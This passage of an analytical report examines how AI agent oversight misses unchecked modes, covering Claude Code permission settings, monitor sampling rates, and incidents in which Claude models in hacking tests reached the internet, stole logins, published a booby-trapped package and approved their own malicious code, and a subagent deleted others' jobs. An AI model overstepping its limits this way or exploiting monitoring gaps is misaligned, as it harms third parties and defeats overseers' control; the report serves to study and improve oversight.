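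This is the most practical of the proposals, since it directs people's limited time to where an error would do the most harm. One weakness is that tiers classify uses, but the danger comes from single actions. A coding agent may spend an hour fixing spelling mistakes and then run one command that wipes a live database. A company that gives the agent one tier will check either the spelling too closely or the command too loosely, so it needs to grade actions as well as agents.

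Grading by purpose would also have missed the July incident, because a laboratory test on a model that no customer could use would probably have ranked low on most scales of harm. The test's designers had switched off some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, to measure everything the models could do.

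## Which modes of operation monitoring and risk assessments leave out

OpenAI ran its July hacking test with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products, so an assessment of the products would have given little idea of what the test agents might do. The same problem can arise with any unit that runs in more than one mode. If an assessor reports a miss rate for a unit under its usual supervision, that rate no longer applies when someone switches the supervision off, starts the unit in a place that never had any, or restarts it after an emergency stop.

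Supervision can itself lead to more work going unchecked. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because tedious permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether.

### Listing every mode

An assessor can look for the gap in four steps:

1. List every mode in which people run the unit, using logs and settings files as well as the manual.
2. Estimate the share of the unit's actions that happen in each mode.
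3. Write down who or what checks an action before it takes effect.
4. Note whether the assessment tested that mode, and for which dangers.

Anthropic's published data on Claude Code could fill in part of such a table. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, so the agent ran commands without approval from the user or an automated reviewer. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing approval for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with standing approvals was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

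A broader figure, 62% of users, includes everyone who had ever used the mode with checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Some of them may have permanently approved only one kind of harmless command. The 25% figure is a better guide to how much work went unchecked, but it covers only how sessions began and leaves out runs that a script starts with no user present.

| Mode | Who or what checks an action | Use in June 2026 | What Anthropic's August comparison tested |
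|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, at each prompt | No figure | Planted dangerous commands, harm in flagged sessions |
| Manual approval with a broad standing rule | Nobody, for commands the rule covers | 49.5% of command-line users had some rule for shell commands | Nothing separately |
| Auto mode | The automated reviewer | No figure | Planted commands, flagged sessions, inserted attacks, prompt injection |
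| Permission checks off | Nobody | 25% of interactive sessions | Prompt injection only |

The mode with no checks had the least testing. Few prompt injections succeeded in it, but that result does not cover agents that overstep their authority without an attacker. Ji and colleagues and Wu and colleagues ran agents with no checks, and in both experiments slightly more tasks ended badly than under auto mode.

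Standing approvals can also bypass the review that careful users intend. Auto mode ignores broad approval rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who leaves auto mode to follow that advice, but who once wrote a rule allowing any Python program, may see no prompt before a Python command makes such a change.

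### What one miss rate hides

The overall miss rate is an average over the modes, weighted by how many dangerous actions occur in each:

overall miss rate = sum over all modes of (share of dangerous actions × miss rate in that mode)

Suppose agents attempt 400 dangerous actions, spread evenly over all sessions. Three quarters of the sessions have an automated reviewer that misses 11% of these actions, the rate at which auto mode let through the planted commands in Anthropic's study. The other quarter have no checks.

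reviewed sessions: 300 × 0.11 = 33 get through

unchecked sessions: 100 × 1 = 100 get through

In total, 133 of the 400 (33%) get through, although the published miss rate is 11%. Three quarters of those 133 come from the quarter of sessions that the assessment left out.

Improving the reviewer hardly helps. A reviewer that missed half as many dangerous actions would reduce the share that get through from 33% to 29%, and a perfect one would still leave the 25% that happen in unchecked sessions. Moving half of the unchecked sessions to the existing reviewer would reduce the share to 22%. A stricter reviewer could even make things worse if it annoyed people into turning it off. If it missed only 7% of the dangerous actions it checked but drove people to run another 5% of all sessions unchecked, 35% would get through.

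The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In June, many of the supervised sessions had a person answering prompts and no automated reviewer. If those people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the paid testers did, about 90% of all dangerous actions would get through. Only 28% of those would come from the unchecked sessions, so the unassessed mode would be the smaller problem.

Sessions may also be the wrong thing to count, because an agent that never stops to ask can do more in each one. If each unchecked session contained three times as many dangerous actions as a reviewed one, the share of dangerous actions getting through would rise from 33% to more than half. An organisation that wants a usable figure therefore has to count the actions in each mode, and Anthropic does not report those counts.

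### What the new defaults changed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans and stopped charging those users for the extra computation the reviewer needs. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through a cloud provider had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default too within about a month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

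A new default mostly affects people who never chose a mode. Before August, those people were answering permission prompts, so they went from a weak check to a stronger one. Users who had set a different default might see a one-time question about switching, and nothing changed for anyone with a pinned default. The change was therefore least likely to reach people who had deliberately turned the checks off.

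Auto mode may still have drawn some of them back, since it removes most of the interruptions they were avoiding. Anthropic's usage figures date from June, before either change, so the size of that effect is unknown.

By design, the reviewer never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. A user who wants such an action done has to run the command personally or switch to another mode. If they forget to switch back, the rest of the session runs without the reviewer.

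### What the laboratories' documents cover

AI companies describe the safety of their models in system cards, which report tests on one model, and in risk reports, which assess the company's models and safeguards as a whole. The agent safety chapter in one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards is organised by type of misuse and by kind of work, such as coding, operating a computer or browsing the web. Its headings do not divide the tests by permission mode, the division a supervisor would need.

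The risk documents concentrate on catastrophes. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) notes that the report does not aim to cover other harms. That limit is reasonable for a document about sabotage, but it means readers cannot infer from a low risk rating there how often an agent with its checks turned off wipes a customer's database.

The documents are more informative about how Anthropic monitors its own staff's agents. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the 186-page original, lists how much of the company's internal traffic its automatic monitors read after the fact:

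| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning by agents in the common agent programs | All |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other requests that involve tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If a monitor reads a random share *r* of requests, the chance that it reads at least one of a run's *n* requests is

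1 − (1 − r)^n

In a run of 100 requests, at least one is almost certain to be sampled at a rate of 25%, but the chance falls to about 18% at 0.2% and 2% at 0.02%. Even when a request is read, the danger in it may be missed. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Sampling makes sense where most traffic is harmless, and Anthropic puts the most effort into the agents its staff use most. About 50 records a week reach human researchers after a second automatic filter. But the company acknowledges that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It withheld the details from the public version. An earlier Anthropic risk assessment had already listed better coverage of internal monitoring as an aim.

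In one episode from the report, subagents ended up running in an unassessed mode that nobody had chosen. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited made the agent start subagents with permission checks off. One subagent deleted a large number of computing jobs, which people discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

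thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the report's title for the episode as "An instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the switch to unrestricted subagents, but its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive computers.

Contractors' traffic had a similar gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people whom Anthropic's vendors hired to give feedback on its models worked without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the company's logs contained no warning of the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the gap more serious than the change in risk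 rating that most of the press led with.

Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts it had kept for suspicious ones. The search flagged 62, excluding deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse among them. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did no harm, though it depends on another automated check. More generally, an organisation that counts flags to see whether a check is working will count zero both when nothing is wrong and when the check is off. The FAA addresses this problem by requiring facilities to record when they suspend alerts.

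### Test environments that nobody was watching

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

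The models did not have to break out. Each task was to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network, and the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left access open. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it carried on after recognising that the system was real.
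- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

All three ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released models, because the tests were supposed to measure what the models could do unaided. Anthropic argues that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Here, the same mistake removed the containment, and no other safeguard was in place.

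Monitoring did not reveal the problem either. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic started its search on 23 July. The two organisations it had contacted by the time it disclosed the incidents had not noticed the intrusions. The Office of Representative Casar writes in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. That is hard to dispute for the period before the search, which was prompted by another company's disclosure.

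Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company spent the spring tightening security and extending the monitoring of its internal agents, but that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its February 2026 risk report reflects those priorities. The report's appendix on monitoring has headings for Claude Code use and proposed code changes, but none for test environments.

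Sampling is a poor way to find six runs in 141,006. Reading 1% of the transcripts at random would have given a 6% chance of opening any of the six. Anthropic found them because it searched every run for a specific sign, internet access.

A test can be risky even when everyone involved understands the setup. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. According to rud.is, models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real targets in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project and used a second account to approve it.

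Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each test, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor runs live. These practices apply to organisations that run hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards. Other partners also use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing rules for them at the end of August.

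Anthropic wrote in its later analysis that its behavioural auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. This task reproduces the condition under which the models went wrong, so it is more useful than another test in which everything works.

OpenAI attributes a gap in its own monitoring to a similar choice of priorities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on staff who used agents for coding, not on research runs. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools, and by the time of the report it had extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The report gives no percentage that outsiders could use to check progress toward full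 coverage.

In preliminary experiments described in the same report, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding agent, instead of the lighter research set-up. The tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up. The automated reviewer in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tried it on.

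OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what had happened. If they hold, an assessment of Codex could have been accurate and still been no help in predicting the July incident. The research runs also allowed some agents far more reasoning than any OpenAI product does, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the improvised message board. Safety results for an agent that works for an hour may therefore not apply when the same agent works for a day.

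### Isolation and choice

Developers have two replies to complaints about low-supervision modes. The first is that these modes are meant for isolated environments. An agent working on a copy of the code, on a machine with no passwords and no network, can delete everything without doing much harm. If 80 of the 100 unchecked dangerous actions in the illustration happened on such machines, only 53 of the 400 dangerous actions (13%) would get through where they could do serious harm.

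Anthropic has not published how many of its unchecked sessions ran in isolation, so nobody outside the company can say whether 80 is close to right. The figure is open to some doubt because Anthropic itself calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, since each new ability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. People who turn off prompts to save effort are unlikely to want that work. The misconfigured test environments are another reason for doubt, because specialists had believed they were sealed.

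The other reply is that users choose the mode. The Claude Code option that turns the checks off has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic describes it as unsafe in most situations. An engineer who uses it on a personal project has been warned and mostly risks their own work.

A user's choice is a weaker defence when other people bear the harm. The owners of the deleted jobs at Anthropic had not chosen the agent's settings, and the person who started the main agent had not directly chosen unrestricted subagents either. Anthropic doesn't rely on choice for its own staff and is building controls to stop them from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

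Assessors can also exclude users' choices from the start. Reid and colleagues state that they do not examine failures in which a person does not follow the agreed governance. An organisation that uses their framework still has to find out how many of its engineers have turned the checks off against its policy.

### Robotaxis, stopped cars and drones

A robotaxi also has several modes. It drives by itself, waits for advice, drives on advice, stands still after a fault, and sometimes moves with a person at the wheel or on a tow truck. Companies usually support safety claims with crash rates per mile, which suit a car driving by itself. These rates barely reflect a car that blocks an ambulance, because a stationary car covers no miles. Waymo's crash rate would show almost nothing unusual about the evening of the San Francisco blackout.

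Koopman argues that the industry has also excluded its remote staff from the safety claim by arguing that they never drive. If so, a company need not show that the staff, their training or their equipment are good enough for a safety role. Yet they can advise a car on when to enter the oncoming lane and whether to move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. He calls the safety case for this arrangement (the structured argument that it is safe enough) "fundamentally broken".

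Under his preferred remedy, there is always a responsible driver. Either the computer is in charge and its manufacturer is responsible for everything it does, including accepting bad advice, or a qualified person takes over the whole driving task. He recommends against blaming the remote workers, because they would be blamed for the computer's faults. At a minimum, he wants states to require a licence for the type of vehicle, training records, periodic skill tests, and logs that identify the person involved in each remote interaction.

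The logs would do the most to close the gap, because an outsider could use them to count errors per piece of advice. The companies told Senator Markey about their staff's licences and training, but that information doesn't show how well the staff do the job. Koopman is a critic and does not have the companies' internal safety cases, some of which may treat remote advice more seriously than their public statements suggest.

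*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines what has to happen after an automated car carries out its emergency manoeuvre and comes to a safe stop. The paper is about private cars, but the regulations it reviews cover driverless vehicles more broadly. It lists nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from a lost radio link to flash ice or a passenger's behaviour. The main safety standards cover the vehicle only until it stops, and the European Union, Germany, Switzerland and the United States have no detailed rules for what comes next.

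Under EU rules, a self-driving car that has stopped may move again only once its own checks, a remote operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. An international standard from 2024 always requires a person to be involved in restarting. The EU rules give no procedure for removing the car from the road if the cause remains. They also do not specify what should happen after a partial fault, such as the loss of a backup power supply, when the car might still be able to drive somewhere safer.

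The decision falls to a remote operator who may have had nothing to do for hours. In a preprint, Kröger and Brettin write that the operator has to understand the scene inside and outside the car, make sure the cause is gone, plan a way back into traffic, watch the car as it leaves, and hand control back. The operator may be looking after several vehicles at once, perhaps with incomplete data. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely at first and expect them to decline with experience. They offer reasoning and scenarios without measured error rates, but they identify a mode that every automated car will sometimes enter and that the main standards do not assess.

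Drone regulators start from the operation instead of the machine. Operators in Europe whose flights fall outside the simplest category commonly use SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It derives a ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and an air risk from the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. The two risks together give a level from I to VI, which determines how strong the operator's evidence must be for a list of safety objectives.

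The number of drones per pilot is not an input to the basic ground-risk table, so an operator could go from one drone per pilot to ten and keep the same ground risk for each aircraft. The assessment addresses the pilot's workload later, through objectives such as crew training, fitness for duty and control display design. Those objectives can catch excessive workload, provided someone tests the pilot with ten drones rather than one.

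SORA aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. Ten drones flying at once accumulate ten flight hours every hour, and a rate per flight hour accounts for this if their failures are unrelated. But an overloaded pilot or a shared software fault can affect all ten at once, so the assessor has to assess correlated failures separately.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the main European rule on human oversight of AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, resist relying on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

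The article is also relevant to modes of operation because it requires oversight to reduce the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a quarter of sessions ran with checks off, a provider could hardly call that use unforeseeable. It is less clear that this is misuse when the provider itself offers the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out, so a warning in the manual could meet part of the requirement.

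The duty covers few of the systems that people supervise in large numbers. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. In every permission mode, an agent sold for general programming would normally not be covered, but the same agent would be covered if it were sold for sorting university applications.

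Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and drones, which have their own EU safety legislation. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under that legislation. The start dates for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products.

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the Act's poor fit with agents to its assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. But an agent's risks can change mid-session when its user presses two keys to switch modes.
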